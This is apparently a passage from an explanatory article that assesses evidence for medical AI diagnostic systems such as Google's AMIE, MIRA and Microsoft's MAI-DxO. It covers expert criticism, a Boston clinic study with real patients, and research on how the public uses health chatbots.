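In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*, Julie Jacko, who works on health informatics at the University of Edinburgh, called the study's design careful but the comparison somewhat lopsided. The scoring rewarded agreement with guidelines, and Google had built AMIE to look up guidelines and base its plans on them. Physicians are not tied to guidelines in the same way, and an experienced one may have good reason to depart from them. Jacko added that many of AMIE's gains were in the precision and completeness of its plans rather than in clear differences in correctness.

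Her objection is strongest for the measures that mention guidelines. It is weaker for the specialists' overall judgement of whether a plan was appropriate, where AMIE led by 16 to 23 points, though the guidelines may have influenced that judgement too.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that the new paper returned to simulation without addressing a finding from the clinic study, in which physicians wrote more practical and cost-effective plans than AMIE. The repeat-visit study was published later but used an older model than the clinic study did. Dominic Oliver, a psychiatry researcher at Oxford, dated the work to roughly two years before publication. Xing's main point still holds, because a lead over physicians in simulation did not reappear with real patients. He also noted that general-purpose models did about as well as AMIE on one benchmark, the medicines questions, so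 AMIE's strength may come more from general progress in AI than from Google's medical system.

Oliver, who declared consultancy fees from Google DeepMind, was more encouraging about the tools' potential but doubted that actors could stand in for real patients. Actors follow a script in which someone has already decided which symptoms matter, whereas real patients may not recognise an important symptom. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre argued that nobody can ultimately rely on AMIE while outsiders cannot run it. His objection also applies to multimodal AMIE, because Google has not released its code and prompts.

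### Real patients in a Boston clinic

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. Of 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat, and 98 of those attended the appointment.

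The chat was text-only, so patients could not upload photographs, ECGs or documents, and AMIE had no access to their medical records. The study therefore did not test how AMIE handles images from real patients, such as a blurred photograph of a rash, although its software was based directly on the multimodal version.

A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, with instructions to stop it in any of four situations: a risk that patients would harm themselves or others, serious distress caused by the chat, potential for clinical harm, or a request from the patient to end it. No supervisor had to stop a chat. With no events in *n* cases, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the true rate at:

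3 ÷ *n* = 3 ÷ 100 = 3%

The result is therefore compatible with a rate of one dangerous chat in 50, which would be far too many in a large health service.

The preprint describes three cases in which supervisors stepped in without stopping the chat. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the version in *The Lancet*, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. Minor additions may have been counted differently in the two versions.

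Two of the three cases in the preprint concern emergencies, and multimodal AMIE showed the same weakness elsewhere. It did not tell the man with chest pain which symptoms should send him to hospital, and graders in the video study noted consultations in which it gave no advice on warning signs. The clinic study could not properly test for this weakness because its staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and none of the participants had to go to an emergency department. Brodeur and colleagues also excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints.

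The participants were not typical of the clinic's patients. They had to have a laptop or desktop computer and speak English as their primary language. Only 39% gave their age as 50 or over, whereas more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits were by people over 60. Supervisors reported that older patients often took longer, because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to describe. All the participants also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them more careful about what they typed.

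Real patients rated most aspects of the conversation favourably, but their ratings tended to be lower than those from actors in earlier AMIE studies. Fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. The gap between patients and actors was widest on trust, which is not surprising because actors have no private information at stake. Even so, patients' general attitudes towards AI improved after the chat and stayed higher after they had seen the doctor.

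The doctors mostly found the transcripts useful. They returned surveys on 60 visits, but had not had a chance to read the material for 16 of them. For the other 44, they called it helpful for preparing in 33 and somewhat harmful in one. In interviews, doctors said that patients arrived with their thoughts in order, which left more of the visit for discussion. Schaekermann announced the study under a title suggesting that AI could improve relationships between patients and physicians. The interviews make that plausible, but every patient in the study used AMIE, so there were no ordinary visits for comparison.

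### AMIE's diagnoses and plans in the clinic

Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis, or something very close to it, first in 55 of the 98 cases (56%), among the first three in 73, and among the first seven in 88 (90%). Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* also reports agreement in more than half of cases for the *Lancet* version.

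The video version of AMIE, by comparison, put the right diagnosis first in 91% of its scenarios. The two figures come from different systems and different illnesses, but part of the drop would be expected outside a simulation. Scenario writers make sure to include enough clues to reach the answer, while a real patient may have a condition that nobody could identify without an examination or a blood test.

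Even the 56% may be slightly too high. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a doctor's judgement. The doctor who saw the patient could have read AMIE's list first and been swayed by it. AMIE tended to be more accurate in these cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, but the difference was not significant, and complaints that need no test may be easier to diagnose.

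Brodeur and colleagues also had physicians compare AMIE's work with the clinic doctors' work, with much better safeguards than the multimodal study had. They cut the two lists of diagnoses for each patient to the same length, so AMIE gained nothing from listing more. A language model rewrote all the management plans in one format, which removed most differences in style.

| Measure | Result | p-value |
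|---|---|---|
| Quality of the diagnosis list | No significant difference | 0.6 |
| Appropriateness of the plan | No significant difference | 0.1 |
| Safety of the plan | No significant difference | 1.0 |
| Practicality of the plan | Physicians better | 0.003 |
| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | Physicians better | 0.004 |

The raters were also asked to guess which version came from AMIE. They made a guess in 84% of cases and were correct in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were right (59 ÷ 84), compared with 50% by chance. The blinding was therefore imperfect. Brodeur and colleagues report the 59% figure, which counts cases without a guess as failures.

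AMIE's clear lead over physicians disappeared in the clinic study, possibly for several reasons. The doctors worked as they normally do, seeing patients in person or on a call. They could examine the patient and read the medical record, and they had AMIE's transcript to build on. The study therefore compared AMIE alone with doctors who had AMIE's help, which makes a draw on three measures a respectable result for AMIE. The neutral format may also have mattered, if AMIE's polished writing had raised its scores in the earlier studies. The clinic study changed all of these conditions at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

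The physicians may have had the advantage in cost and practicality because AMIE could not examine patients. It therefore had to keep more possibilities open, and each one can add a test. Similarly, in the multimodal study, AMIE offered the woman with bumps on her forearm a possible biopsy for a harmless condition. Specialists in that study rated AMIE's plans as more appropriate than the physicians' plans, but the published measures did not include a separate score for cost.

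Another finding raises doubts about how AMIE determines when to stop asking questions. Brodeur and colleagues extracted the probabilities that AMIE gave to its diagnoses during each chat. AMIE's confidence rose as the chats went on, but the rise was similar whether the final diagnosis was right or wrong. Dolphin and Knowles' tests with skin photographs had raised a similar doubt about multimodal AMIE, whose control program relies on the model's confidence. Brodeur and colleagues note that physicians' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy.

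### MIRA and MAI-DxO

Two systems from outside Google have also beaten physicians in simulations. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues built MIRA, which works inside a copy of a hospital's record software (*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, 2026). It can question the patient, order blood tests and scans, prescribe drugs and arrange an admission. The cases came from the records of real patients with one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia. A language model played each patient and could use only the information about the illness in the original notes.

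MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians working under the same conditions. A group of four residents and two board-certified physicians reached 71.1%. Xing points out that MIRA ordered about twice as many blood tests as the doctors, and that its lead came mostly from conditions with clear test results. MIRA was less accurate on pneumonia and urinary infections, two common reasons for going to an emergency department.

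MIRA's results show that an AI system can do well on cases that were not written for an examination. They are weaker evidence of how well it would interview real people, because the simulated patient was unusually consistent. When Ferber and colleagues reworded a question, the simulated patient's answers agreed 99.4% of the time, whereas the actor with chest pain in the multimodal study contradicted himself even with a script.

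Microsoft's MAI-DxO also asks questions and orders tests one step at a time. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), it diagnosed more accurately than generalist physicians in a peer-reviewed simulation study and chose tests with a lower estimated cost.

That last result suggests that an AI doctor can be trained or instructed to weigh the price of a test and avoid wasteful ones, although AMIE was weak on cost in the clinic. But the saving, like the accuracy, comes from simulated cases. It does not show what happens when a patient refuses a scan, cannot get an appointment for one, or has an illness that would have passed without it.

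### Patients without a script

Studies of ordinary people using chatbots have found less encouraging results. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When language models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Participants often left out important details when consulting the models, and they did not always use a correct suggestion.

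AMIE should be less prone to the first problem, because it interviews patients rather than relying on them to know what to mention. The clinic study supports this to some extent, since physicians who read the transcripts rated AMIE's history-taking favourably in most cases. The second problem is still open, because nobody has shown what patients would do if they had only AMIE's advice. Every patient in the clinic study had an appointment within days, at which a doctor could correct a misunderstanding.

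Using actors may also hide a drawback of telling patients that AMIE is a machine. Nagda and colleagues cite research in which people described their symptoms less well when they believed they were talking to a chatbot rather than a physician. Actors who recognise AMIE still follow a script, so this effect would mostly not show up in the multimodal study. It could lower AMIE's accuracy with real patients, who in most countries would have to know they were talking to a machine.

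Some evidence suggests that AI advice can help people make better decisions about where to go for care. Xi (2026), writing for the medical news site *2 Minute Medicine*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of patients who used an AI platform to assess their own symptoms. The platform reduced their uncertainty and promoted more appropriate use of health services. The study looked at what patients intended to do and what care they then received, which is closer to real life than a grader's opinion of a transcript. It does not show whether anyone's health improved.

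To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign real patients to care with or without AMIE, then compare missed diagnoses, hospital admissions and recovery. None of Google's three studies did this. Palepu and Schaekermann mention a nationwide randomized study of AI in virtual care, which Google is running with the American company Included Health. The study was still under way in August 2026, and their announcement includes no results or list of the outcomes the study will measure.
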